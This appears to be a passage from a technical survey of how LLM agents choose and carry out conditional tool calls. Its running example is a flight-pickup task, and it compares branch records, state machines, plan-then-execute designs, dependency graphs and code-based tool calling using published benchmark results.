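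A plan can also expose a problem with the tool. Suppose the flight's estimated landing were 23:45. The pickup, half an hour later, would be at 00:15 on 13 December, but `reschedule_pickup` accepts only a time. A call with "00:15" would be valid but might send the car almost a day early. An agent that has written "00:15 on 13 December" in its plan might notice that the tool doesn't accept a date, and tell the user before changing the booking.

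## Stating intermediate results and the chosen branch

A parameter plan helps an agent fill in a call it has already chosen. Often, though, the agent must first choose the call based on something it has just looked up. It gets a value, tests a condition against it, then selects and follows the matching branch. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this conditional execution in *AGENTARMOR*. Their system analyses an agent's steps as if they were a computer program, to catch instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page. The flight task comes from one of their examples, in which the flight is three hours late.

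### A record of the branch

Suppose the airline now expects flight XY123 to land at 21:00, three hours after its scheduled time. Before the second call, the agent could write this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed value | Scheduled landing 18:00, estimated landing 21:00, so the delay is 180 minutes |
| Condition | The delay is more than 120 minutes |
| Truth value | True |
| Branch | Reschedule the pickup to 30 minutes after landing |
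| Next call | `reschedule_pickup(pickup_id="P-482", new_time="21:30")` |

Free-form reasoning might contain all of this too, but with separate fields, each kind of error shows up in a different place.

| Field | Faulty entry | The agent's error |
|---|---|---|
| Observed value | The delay is 150 minutes | It counted from the pickup time, 18:30 |
| Condition | The delay is at least 120 minutes | It misquoted the user's rule |
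| Truth value | False | It got the comparison of 180 with 120 wrong |
| Branch | Confirm the pickup | It took the branch for "false" after writing "true" |
| Next call | `confirm_pickup(pickup_id="P-482")` | It decided to reschedule and then made the other call |

Some of these errors don't change the outcome. A delay of 150 minutes is also over the limit, so the agent would still reschedule the pickup correctly and would pass a test that checks only the final booking. If the delay were only slightly over two hours, the same mistake would lead the agent to choose the wrong branch.

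Misquoting the condition matters only when the delay is exactly two hours, because "more than 120 minutes" is then false and "at least 120 minutes" is true. Under the user's rule, the agent should confirm the pickup in that case, which sends a car at 18:30 for a flight that lands at 20:00. The rule has a similar effect for any delay between half an hour and two hours. Recording the landing time next to the decision doesn't correct the rule, but an agent that notices the conflict can ask the user about it.

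Missing data is more dangerous. If the airline gives no estimated landing time, the condition is neither true nor false, and the word "otherwise" in the user's request invites the agent to confirm the pickup because nothing shows that the flight is late. The truth value therefore needs a third option. For a delay of d minutes:

- d > 120: reschedule
- d ≤ 120: confirm
- d unknown: check again later or ask the user

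### Where conditional behavior breaks

Models follow conditional instructions much less reliably than plain ones. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, collected 707 instructions based on 50 real agent applications, including the coding assistant Cursor. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. Some requirements always applied, and others applied only under a condition. These are the shares that four models met:

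| Model | Plain requirements | Conditional requirements |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 57.5% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% |

A model can fail a conditional requirement because it doesn't recognize that the condition holds, or because it can't or doesn't do what the requirement demands. To tell these apart, the researchers removed the condition from every conditional requirement that each model had failed, so that the requirement always applied. If the model then complied, they counted the original failure as an error of condition checking. More than 30% of the failures were of this kind. In the others, up to about 70%, the model still did not comply after the condition was removed. Having the model write down whether the condition holds would address only the condition-checking errors, which are the smaller group.

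Even the 30% may be too high, since deleting the condition also makes an instruction shorter and more emphatic, which could help a model that had already interpreted the condition correctly. The scores also omit the opposite error, applying a requirement when its condition is not met, because Qi and colleagues did not score requirements in those cases. An agent would make this error if it rescheduled the pickup for a flight that was on time. The conditions also depended on the request or on the model's own answer, such as whether it used a certain format, rather than on a value that a tool had returned.

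Agents often never call the tool that would give them the value a decision depends on. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.6 36B on 285 tasks, five times each. Each task came with a manual of procedures, on subjects such as airline bookings, cabin safety and buying office equipment. GPT-5.4 turned the manuals into checks on which calls an agent had to make, which it had to avoid and which had to come first. It also wrote a separate formal model of the same rules, and a logic solver searched for sequences of calls where the checks and the formal model gave different results. The researchers used these conflicts to repair the checks, then inspected the remaining tasks by hand.

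The agents failed 10,895 checks. In 58% of these, the agent never made a required call, or never made it with the right arguments. In another 18%, the agent broke a rule about order because it never made the call the rule depended on, and in 20% it made a forbidden call. In only 2% did it make the right calls in the wrong order. The missing calls were mostly lookups. For example, missing `get_flight_status` calls accounted for 306 failed checks in the airline tasks. These percentages are shares of failed checks rather than failed runs, and an agent that skips one lookup can fail several checks.

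Anand and colleagues also counted how often an agent changed something before it had looked anything up. In the cabin-safety tasks, this happened in 35% of attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 66% of those by Gemma 4. Qwen3.6 never did it in the airline and retail tasks, where it was the most successful model. The researchers suggest that its habit of reading first explains its lead.

Their own retail results make this less convincing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 never wrote before reading there either, yet they succeeded in only about 29% of attempts. gpt-oss-20b wrote first most often, in 8.4% of attempts, but succeeded in 41.8%. An agent can pass this test by looking up one thing, even if it never looks up what it needs.

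In one retail task, a user asked to swap an item in an order that the shop's rules no longer allowed the agent to change. In all five attempts, Qwen3.6 made six lookups and correctly changed nothing, while Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 looked up the order and then tried to change it each time. An order's details include its status, so these two models had probably received the deciding value and still taken the wrong branch. The observed-value field would not have helped them unless they had filled it with the status.

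Agents that fetch a value usually use it, at least on simple questions. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that each required a tool. The tools returned invented values that contradicted what a model was likely to remember, so Soni could tell from the answer whether the model had used the result. Eighteen of the 19 models skipped the tool more often than they ignored its result. They skipped it in 12% to 29% of tasks. Seventeen models ignored the result in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks, Llama-3.1-70B in 11.2% and Llama-3.1-8B in 30.4%. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result cleanly in 86.3% of tasks.

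Soni acknowledges that an ignored result does not prove that the model answered from memory. A model might also have good reason to doubt a tool that returns an implausible value. More importantly for agents, each question needed only a simple lookup, whereas Song and colleagues found that models misjudged simple comparisons in a crowded context.

### Judging the branch and getting there

Current frontier models can judge an action well when given the facts, but often act before collecting the facts themselves. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested five models on 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. They ran each model in both the harness (the software that runs the agent's loop) associated with its family and a shared ReAct loop.

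In the static cases, the model only had to judge whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. In the single-action cases, it had to investigate and then take exactly one correct action. A program checked whether the agent had established every required fact about the right record before acting. Reading the amount of one charge, for instance, did not count as evidence about another charge of the same amount. The table shows the results in each model's own harness.

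| Model | Correct static judgments | Single-action cases completed | Acted before the evidence was complete | Succeeded when acting on complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% | 97.7% |

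The last two columns give percentages of the attempts in which the agent acted. Across the ten combinations of model and harness, agents acted too early in 37% to 67% of these attempts. Once they had the evidence, they succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine combinations and 83% in the tenth. The static and single-action columns cover different cases, but the gap remained when the researchers gave three of the agents the same cases in both forms. These agents judged at least 95% of the cases correctly but completed at most 52%.

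The standard for acting "too early" is strict. The agents never saw the list of required facts, and an action that was permitted, correct and successful could still count as a failure because the agent had not checked one of them. Some of the early actions may have been reasonable inferences. In a bank or a hospital, though, an agent that skips these checks will eventually make a mistake because of it.

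Lin and colleagues also made one decisive record unavailable to DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen in 43 single-action cases. The agents acted less often than before, but still acted in 47% to 54% of the cases they completed. Of the 66 runs in which an agent acted without the record, 65 included a call to the tool that should have supplied it.

An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect on any of the three models. Oddly, the agents did better when the requester claimed that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory. They acted in 6 to 10 of 43 cases, down from 20 to 23. Perhaps the claim drew attention to the missing record. A compulsory field might do the same, because the agent would have to enter a value or write "unknown", but the researchers did not test one.

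Intermediate results matter even more when one action depends on another. If a refund returns the number R42, a later message to the customer has to contain that number and not one from a different refund. The ten combinations completed between 12% and 65% of the cases with a chain of such actions. In 12% to 80% of these cases, the agents reached an action with a requirement still unresolved.

### What stating the branch adds

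No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of making an agent declare its branch. In a fair test, two groups of agents would write down the same observed values, but only one group would also state whether the condition is true and which branch it will take. The test would need to include delays just below, at and just above the limit, and some cases with no data.

The closest evidence comes from Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025), in *Attentive Reasoning Queries*. They work for Emcie, the company behind Parlant, a framework for customer-service agents. Developers who use Parlant write rules of the form "when X, then Y", and the model fills in a form for each rule before the agent acts. A shortened form for the flight rule might look like this:

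```json
{
  "condition": "the flight is delayed by more than two hours",
  "condition_application_rationale": "The delay is three hours.",
  "condition_applies": true,
  "action": "reschedule the pickup",
  "guideline_previously_applied": "no",
  "applies_score": 10
}
```

A score of 6 or more activates the rule, and the agent can call a tool only if a rule attached to that tool is active. The model judges the condition, and ordinary software uses that judgment to control which tools are available.

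Karov and colleagues tested the forms with GPT-4o, five times per scenario. In 22 scenarios about which rules applied, the model selected exactly the right set 70.4% of the time with no reasoning, 80.9% with free-form reasoning and 84.2% with the form. In 65 scenarios that tested the whole agent, the corresponding success rates were 85.3%, 87.8% and 92.2%.

Most of the gain in selecting rules came from reasoning of any kind. The form led free-form reasoning there by only about four runs out of 110, which could easily be chance. The comparison also favored the form, because all three versions had worked examples in their prompts but only the form's examples showed how to reason. The examples for free-form reasoning gave just the final response. The worked examples in Anthropic's rule-checking prompt for the think tool cause a similar problem.

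The form also records much more than the chosen branch, including whether the agent has already carried out the rule and whether it should do so again. For example, an agent should offer a pizza discount once but avoid recommending pineapple throughout the conversation. The scenarios that agents passed only with the form generally involved either this kind of repetition or invented facts and services. The results therefore support recording what the agent has already done more than they support stating whether a condition is true.

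Karov and colleagues suggest that the form works because the model repeats a rule just before applying it, when the rule is most likely to influence the output, but they did not test this. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) offers some indirect support from measurements of attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier word affects the next one. When free-form reasoning made models worse at following instructions, they generally gave less attention to the words of those instructions while answering. But the lower attention may not have caused the failures, and the measurements did not involve a restated rule.

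The form used fewer tokens than free-form reasoning for selecting rules (289 against 405), but more for tool calls (550 against 180), which had many more fields to fill in. A branch record with five short fields should use fewer tokens than the tool-call form. However, an agent can still fail to make the call it has stated, as some Llama models did in tests by Sun and colleagues.

This evidence most strongly supports including the observed-value field, because agents often act without the value that the decision depends on and usually act correctly once they have it. The truth value and branch are easy to add and easy for software to check, but it is unknown whether writing them down makes the agent choose better.

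### Moving the branch into code

A developer can also take the decision away from the model. For the flight task, one new tool could do the lookup, the comparison and the action:

```python
def settle_pickup(flight, date, pickup, limit=120, margin=30):
    status = check_flight_status(flight, date)
    if status.estimated is None:
        return "No estimated landing time. Ask the user."
    delay = minutes_between(status.scheduled, status.estimated)
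    if delay > limit:
        new_time = add_minutes(status.estimated, margin)
        return reschedule_pickup(pickup, new_time)
    return confirm_pickup(pickup)
```

An agent that calls this tool can't skip the lookup, get the comparison wrong or take the wrong branch. It can still enter the wrong flight number, or a 60-minute limit when the user said two hours.

Longer procedures that include questions to the user suit a state machine, which is a list of states and the permitted moves between them. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Thinker, an agent built at Meta that uses state machines for a shop's business rules. The model talks to the customer and treats each state machine as a tool. It can start one, fill in details such as an order number, and move it forward when the customer supplies what the current state requires.

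To change an order, for example, the model first calls the relevant state machine with the proposed changes. The code checks whether the shop allows them and returns a confirmation message for the customer, but it changes the order only after the model reports that the customer has agreed. The state machine for changing items also has the agent ask about the delivery address first, because the shop's system can't change the address afterwards. Thinker can also hide tools that the current state does not allow, a precaution similar to the checks software makes before a call.

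Other designs give code control of the whole process. In LangGraph, an open-source framework, a developer can build an email assistant as a graph of steps. A model classifies each message, code routes spam and legitimate mail to different steps, and a model drafts the replies. Thinker leaves the conversation to the model and puts only the rules in code, so the customer can change the subject without breaking the procedure.

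Wu and colleagues tested Thinker on the retail tasks of τ-bench, averaging five runs. They added its parts one after another to an ordinary agent, with these success rates:

| Addition | Llama-3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Better simulated customer | 49.6% | 68.3% |
| Several calls at once | 50.6% | 71.7% |
| Search tools that use a model | 60.9% | 71.8% |
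| Improved lookup tools | 62.3% | 71.7% |
| State machines | 77.9% | 80.3% |
| Shorter, more relevant context and prompt changes | 81.9% | 82.6% |

State machines produced the largest gains for both models, 15.6 points for Llama and 8.6 for GPT-4o. These gains are well above the standard deviation between runs, which was roughly two to four points. Llama started far behind GPT-4o but almost caught up once all the additions were in place. Code can apparently provide part of what a stronger model contributes to such tasks.

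However, the state machines also checked arguments, supplied wording for the agent's messages and added instructions for the current state, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects from that of selecting branches. The researchers wrote the state machines for this shop's rules and reported no results on another set of tasks. They also corrected errors and ambiguities in some tasks for both the ordinary agent and Thinker, so the scores in the table can be compared fairly with each other but not with other τ-bench results. Both models date from 2024. GPT-4o's smaller gain suggests that a current model might gain even less, although the results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 leave plenty of room for improvement from a tool that makes the necessary lookups itself.

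Rules written in code cover only the cases someone foresaw. A shop knows its return policy in advance, but a user can add a condition like the two-hour limit at any time. For such one-off conditions, the model could fill in the observed value and the condition, and a short general program could work out whether the condition holds and which branch to take.

Wu and colleagues did not measure how Thinker handles cases outside its rules, but one failure they list gives some idea. A customer wanted to cancel part of an order, which the shop does not allow, and the agent gave up and transferred the conversation to a human. The transfer ended the task before the customer could also ask for a change of address, which was possible. Transferring whenever no rule fits is safe, but it can also cause failures. In the airline, retail and telecom tasks of *MANTRA*, an unnecessary transfer to a human was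 the most common forbidden call.

Worse, code can treat an unforeseen case as an ordinary one. If flight XY123 diverts to another city and lands there at 21:00, `settle_pickup` will find a three-hour delay and send the car to the original airport at 21:30. A model that read a full status report might notice the different airport, but the function uses only the two times. As in Thinker, the function could first return its proposed call with the full flight status, so that the model can reject the call before anything changes.

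## Writing the whole plan before execution

A function like `settle_pickup` works only if a developer foresaw the task. In plan-then-execute, the model writes all the steps itself after reading the request and before calling any tool. Supporters hope that a model will choose better tool calls by considering the whole task at once than by picking each call as it comes, and will finish in fewer model calls.

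### The planner, the executor and the replanner

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the parts of an agent that plans before it executes. The planner, usually a strong model, turns the request into a plan that software can read, such as a JSON list with a description and required tool for each step. The executor carries out the steps one at a time. It can be a few lines of code, a small model that turns each step into a call, or an agent with its own ReAct loop. If the system allows replanning, the results go back to the planner, which can rewrite the remaining steps. At the end, a model writes the reply to the user.

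For the flight task, the planner might write this list:

1. Get the status of flight XY123 on 12 December 2026.
2. If the estimated landing is more than two hours late, move pickup P-482 to 30 minutes after it. Otherwise, confirm the pickup.
3. Tell the user what happened.

An agent in a ReAct loop would choose only the first of these steps before making a tool call. The two designs also differ in how often they use a model and how much text the model has to process.

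| Design | Model calls for the flight task | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 3 (two tool calls and the reply) | The schemas, the request and everything so far, every time |
| List of steps, with a second model as executor | 4 (the plan, two tool calls and the reply) | For each tool call, only the current step and the results it needs |
| Program with both branches | 2 (the program and the reply) | The schemas and request at the start, and the program's output at the end |

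Planning therefore doesn't save model calls by itself. On a task this short, it adds one call unless ordinary software can carry out the plan. Having the planner review the plan after the status check would add another.

The savings grow with the length of the task. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, derived formulas for how much text each design feeds to the model. In a simplified version, B is the number of tokens in the instructions, schemas and request, u is the number that each step adds, and n is the number of tool calls. A ReAct loop rereads everything at every step, so its total input is

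(n + 1)B + u × n(n + 1)/2.

If software executes the plan, the model reads the instructions once to write the plan and once to write the reply, for a total of

2B + nu.

With B = 1,000 and u = 200, the flight task's two tool calls require 3,600 tokens of input in a ReAct loop and 2,400 with a plan. Ten tool calls require 22,000 tokens in a ReAct loop and 4,000 with a plan. Many providers now charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so the difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens.

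### Placeholders for unknown results

A planner can't write down a value that no tool has returned yet. ReWOO ("reasoning without observation") solves this with placeholders. The planner gives each step's result a name, such as #E1, and uses that name in later steps. Software runs the steps in order and replaces each name with the actual result. A component called the solver then reads the plan and the results and writes the answer.

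In this format, a plan to move the pickup might look like this:

```
Plan: Find out when the flight will land.
#E1 = check_flight_status[XY123, 2026-12-12]
Plan: Work out the new pickup time.
#E2 = LLM[Add 30 minutes to the estimated landing in #E1. Give only the time.]
Plan: Move the pickup.
#E3 = reschedule_pickup[P-482, #E2]
```

The second step calls a language model, which ReWOO treats as another tool, to do the addition. But the plan can't include a condition, so the agent would move the pickup even if the flight were on time. ReWOO suits questions whose steps are the same whatever the tools return.

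Xu and colleagues compared it with ReAct on such questions, using gpt-3.5-turbo for both. The last column gives the better of two results without tools, one with chain-of-thought and one without.

| Test | Accuracy, ReAct → ReWOO | Tokens per question, ReAct → ReWOO | Best accuracy without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.8% → 42.4% | 9,795 → 1,986 | 41.6% |
| TriviaQA | 59.4% → 66.6% | 4,213 → 1,341 | 80.6% |
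| GSM8K | 62.0% → 62.4% | 1,874 → 1,089 | 67.4% |
| StrategyQA | 64.6% → 66.6% | 1,686 → 1,287 | 64.6% |
| Physics questions | 64.1% → 66.0% | 2,163 → 1,226 | 62.2% |
| Sports questions | 58.6% → 61.3% | 1,720 → 854 | 68.0% |
| Questions on a 2023 speech | 64.8% → 70.2% | 1,840 → 1,049 | 60.8% |

ReWOO used far fewer tokens without losing accuracy. The paper reports an average "absolute" accuracy gain of 4.4% on the first six tests, but the figures in its table give an average of 2.6 percentage points, and 4.4% is roughly the relative gain. The gain on the physics test is one question out of 53. The 64% reduction in tokens comes largely from HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and the reduction on the other four public tests was about 40%. The model did better without tools on three of the seven tests, so these are not ideal tests of tool use.

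To find out why an agent could do better by ignoring results until the end, Xu and colleagues read 100 failed HotpotQA runs each from ReAct and ReWOO. They found bad reasoning in 76 of the ReAct runs and 51 of the ReWOO runs. ReAct ran out of context space in 18 runs, often because it kept switching between two tools that had both failed, while ReWOO never did. But ReWOO's solver more often gave a wrong answer after every earlier step had gone right (11 runs against 3), and its plans sometimes relied on false expectations. One plan called for looking up a person on Wikipedia and extracting their age, but the page didn't give it.

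The ReWOO paper also reports a test in which every tool returned "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to zero and ReWOO's to 13.2%. The paper calls this robustness, but ReWOO's correct answers must have come from the model's memory or from guesses. Answering that way might be acceptable in a quiz, but an agent that reschedules a car without any flight data is worse than one that gives up.

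A planner that never sees tool results is easier to train, because its training examples need only requests and plans. Xu and colleagues trained a 7B LLaMA model on about 2,000 GPT-3.5 plans that had led to correct answers. As a planner, it roughly matched GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and StrategyQA.

### Graphs and parallel calls

ReWOO runs its steps one after another even when they are independent. If the user were meeting passengers from two flights, an agent could check both flights at once. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMCompiler, which runs independent calls in parallel. Its planner writes a dependency graph that links each call to the calls whose results it needs. For example, the graph for comparing two companies' market values has two searches that depend on no other call and a division that depends on both searches.

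A simple program starts every call whose inputs are ready, fills in the placeholders as results arrive, and then starts the calls that depend on them. It can start the first calls while the planner is still writing the later ones.

Kim and colleagues compared LLMCompiler with ReAct and with OpenAI's parallel function calling, which was then a new feature. They used gpt-3.5-turbo on HotpotQA and film recommendations, and gpt-4-turbo on ParallelQA, their own set of 113 questions that combine searches with arithmetic. Each cell gives accuracy, time per question and cost per 1,000 questions.

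| Test | ReAct | OpenAI's parallel calls | LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.5%, 7.1 s, $5.00 | 62.1%, 4.4 s, $2.66 | 62.0%, 4.0 s, $1.47 |
| Film recommendations | 72.5%, 20.5 s, $20.46 | 77.0%, 7.4 s, $6.14 | 77.1%, 5.5 s, $3.04 |
| ParallelQA | 89.1%, 35.9 s, $480 | 87.3%, 19.3 s, $260 | 89.4%, 16.7 s, $103 |

Accuracy was about the same for all three methods except on the film task, where both parallel methods beat ReAct. The gain of about 9% in the paper's abstract is for LLaMA-2 70B on ParallelQA, where ReAct got stuck repeating calls on about a fifth of the questions. (The latencies listed for that model contradict the speedup printed beside them, so its time savings are unclear.)

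Most of the time saved came from making calls in parallel, which OpenAI's feature also did without planning the whole task. Agents in a ReAct loop can now do this too. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) still calls ReAct the default design for agents and notes that parallel tool calls partly make up for its slowness. A graph still has an advantage when calls depend on one another. For a question that needs searches, then sums, then a comparison, OpenAI's method ran the model three times to choose the calls, while LLMCompiler planned them all at once.

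LLMCompiler's biggest gain in accuracy came on the online shopping test WebShop. With gpt-4, it bought the right item in 55.6% of cases, compared with 35.2% for ReAct. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the figures were 48.2% and 19.8%. Kim and colleagues observed that ReAct tended to buy before it knew enough about the options, a problem Lin and colleagues also found in much newer agents. LLMCompiler had a tool that opened every item on the results page, usually ten, and collected the details. The result is good evidence for examining the options before buying, but a ReAct agent with the same tool might have done as well.

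### A small model trained to plan

Wei, Dong and colleagues (*Beyond ReAct*, 2025) trained small models to write dependency graphs. They argue that ReAct falls into "local optimization traps" because it chooses one step at a time. Their planner outputs a graph whose nodes are tools and whose edges show which tool needs another's output. GPT-4o then carries out the plan.

To make training data, they had DeepSeek-V3 write workflows as graphs, using a library of 4,535 tools, and invent a request for each one. DeepSeek-V3 then planned again from the request alone, and this new graph became the correct answer. The last step removes plans that no one could have guessed from a vague request. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to imitate 3,000 examples, and followed this with reinforcement learning on tasks that the models sometimes solved and sometimes failed.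 The reward for a graph was:

- −10 if software could not read it or if it contained a cycle, which would leave steps waiting for each other forever
- −2 if parts of it had no connection to the rest
- otherwise 5 times the F1 score of its edges, plus 5 if the whole graph was correct

On 500 hard requests, the 8B planner produced exactly the expected graph 31.9% of the time, up from 29.5% before reinforcement learning. With only a prompt, Claude 3.7 did so 10.6% of the time and GPT-4o 9.8%. The trained planner's F1 score was 0.90 for choosing tools but only 0.66 for identifying the dependencies between them.

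Exact matches are a harsh and somewhat unfair measure. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the expected graphs, yet it reproduced them for only 8.2% of the hard requests and 51.1% of the easy ones. Many requests probably have several good plans, and a model trained on DeepSeek-V3's plans has an advantage in producing the one that is scored as correct.

Completed tasks are better evidence. Wei and colleagues used StableToolBench, a version of ToolBench with stored and simulated tool responses, and averaged pass rates across its six categories.

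| Method | Tasks completed | Average number of inference steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ReAct | 48.2% | 3.9 |
| GPT-4, DFSDT | 70.3% | 10.5 |
| GPT-3.5, DFSDT | 66.7% | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B planner with GPT-4o as executor | 59.8% | 2.3 |

The planner beat ReAct by almost 12 points and used fewer steps. But DFSDT, a search method that lets the model back out of a failing path and try another, completed more tasks, even with GPT-3.5. DFSDT needed several times as many steps, so the trained planner is a good choice when speed or cost matters most.

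Wei and colleagues conclude that a better planning strategy can matter more than a more capable model. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the executor was GPT-4o and the ReAct baselines used other models. Running GPT-4o in an ordinary ReAct loop would have made the comparison fair.

### Programs as plans

None of these formats has a place for the flight task's condition, but a program does. The idea of having models act through code is not new. The 2024 method CodeAct raised success by up to 20% on tasks with several tools and needed 30% fewer turns, according to Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*. Current Claude models can call tools this way through an official feature. Leaving out two small functions for working with clock times, a model might write this for the flight:

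```python
status = json.loads(await check_flight_status(
    {"flight_number": "XY123", "date": "2026-12-12"}))
delay = minutes_between(status["scheduled"], status["estimated"])
if delay > 120:
    new_time = add_minutes(status["estimated"], 30)
    print(await reschedule_pickup({"pickup_id": "P-482", "new_time": new_time}))
else:
    print(await confirm_pickup({"pickup_id": "P-482"}))
```

Like `settle_pickup`, this protects against a wrong comparison, but the model writes it for one request, so no developer has to foresee the two-hour limit. The model can still write the wrong condition, and this version has no branch for a missing landing time.

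Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains how such a program runs. Claude writes Python code, which runs in an isolated container. When the code calls a tool, the code pauses while the developer's application runs the tool and returns the result to it. Only what the program prints at the end enters Claude's context, not the individual tool results. If a manager wants to know which of 20 employees went over budget, one script can look up all 20 and return a few names instead of thousands of expense items.

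In Anthropic's internal tests, this cut input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools and didn't change accuracy. On two web search benchmarks, performance improved by an average of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens. But scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8% on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with airline, retail and telecom service tasks. The agent in those tasks makes only one or two calls per turn, so a program has little to combine. The flight task is about as short, and the main reason to use a program there would be to make the comparison reliable, not to lower the cost.

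A developer who switches to programs also loses one safeguard against malformed arguments, because Anthropic doesn't support its strict mode for tools called from code.

The broadest recent comparison of code with JSON calls is the one by Patel and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers. They gave 14 models 309 tasks from the fourth version of the Berkeley leaderboard, and 11 did at least as well with code. These are some of the results:

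| Model | JSON calls | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |

The three large losses came from a trivial formatting error. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini wrote the characters "\n" where their scripts needed actual line breaks, so any script longer than one line crashed. Patel and colleagues describe this as a weakness of older models, but that is only partly right, because GPT-5.4 mini came out seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which didn't make the mistake. A developer could probably fix it with a line of code that repairs the script before it runs.

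The gains for GPT-5.6 are harder to interpret. With JSON calls, Sol and Terra scored well below GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which suggests that something about the JSON set-up or the scoring lowered their results.

More importantly for plans, the tools in this test only returned a record of their own arguments. When a later call needed an earlier result, the model had to work out that result itself and write it into the script. On 52 such chains of 2 to 20 calls, code raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 80.8% to 96.2% but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 88.5% to 73.1%, and seven of the 14 models did worse with code. No model can work out when flight XY123 will land, so the test measures how well models write calls in code, not how well they write programs that react to tool results.

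Code had a clearer advantage when a task required many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began omitting JSON calls when a request needed 70 to 72 of them. With code, it made all 100 calls in the largest test.

### When the plan meets the world

A plan written before the first call can't reflect what the agent learns later. Xu and colleagues give an example from the household game AlfWorld, where an agent has to put a vase in a safe. The room has twelve shelves, five drawers and four cabinets, and the vase could be in any of them. A planner that can't look has to write a step for every place, while an agent in a ReAct loop can stop searching when it finds the vase.

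Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that writing the plan first matters, in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*. They tested GPT-4o on AppWorld, where an agent does everyday tasks such as sending payments and emails through 457 functions in nine simulated apps. AppWorld checks the final state to see whether the agent made all the required changes and no others. They compared a ReAct agent with a plan-then-execute agent, which divided each task into subtasks and then handled each subtask in its own ReAct loop.

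Both agents saw worked examples of similar tasks. On this benchmark, two well-chosen examples raised the ReAct agent's success rate from 35.1% to 65.8%. Examples of subtasks are shorter, so the planning agent had room for more of them, but it still did worse than the ReAct agent. Gupta and colleagues think this is probably because it planned before executing anything, which can make the plan inaccurate. They didn't test this explanation, and the planning agent could also have lost information between subtasks.

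People who favor planning have three replies to the objection.

**Replan when something changes.** If flight XY123 diverted to another city, a replanner could respond, but neither `settle_pickup` nor the program above would detect the change. Del Rosario and colleagues argue that replanning is also a better way to recover from errors, because the planner can reconsider the whole task, whereas a ReAct agent may keep repeating the failed call. Someone still has to decide when to replan. Replanning after every result loses most of the efficiency gained by planning ahead, and replanning only after an error message would miss the diversion, since the status check itself succeeded.

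There is little measured evidence for replanning. Kim and colleagues tested it with LLMCompiler on 100 instances of the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. LLMCompiler planned one round of attempts, kept the most promising and planned again. With GPT-4, it solved 75.3% of the games in an average of 84 seconds, compared with 74.0% in 241 seconds for Tree-of-Thoughts, an earlier search method. But Tree-of-Thoughts also reconsiders its options after each round, so the experiment measures the benefit of running steps in parallel, not of replanning.

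Wei and colleagues report that DTA-Llama, a rival system that works over several turns, completed more tasks than their planner. They attribute this largely to its chance to correct errors along the way. DTA-Llama needed an average of 2.48 steps and their planner 2.29, so if they are right, the ability to adapt added very few steps.

**Plans can include branches.** Kim and colleagues note that a planner can prepare a simple if-else choice in advance and leave the selection until the result is known, but they recommend replanning for more complex branching. Programs can handle some of that complex branching without replanning. A loop that opens one place after another until it finds the vase takes a few lines, however many shelves the room has. *Programmatic tool calling* includes a similar loop that checks servers until one works.

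Code does badly when the next step depends on judgment. If the airline announced the delay in a long email that also mentioned a different airport, the program would need a model to read it. Anthropic lists tasks as a poor fit for programs when Claude has to reason about each result before making the next call.

The planner can work only at a high level, setting broad goals such as "find out when the flight lands" and "arrange the pickup", and leave the calls to a ReAct agent. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend this hybrid for complex steps, but essentially the same design lost to plain ReAct in the AppWorld experiment. An executor that can adapt within a subtask can't repair a bad division into subtasks, so a high-level plan probably needs replanning as well.

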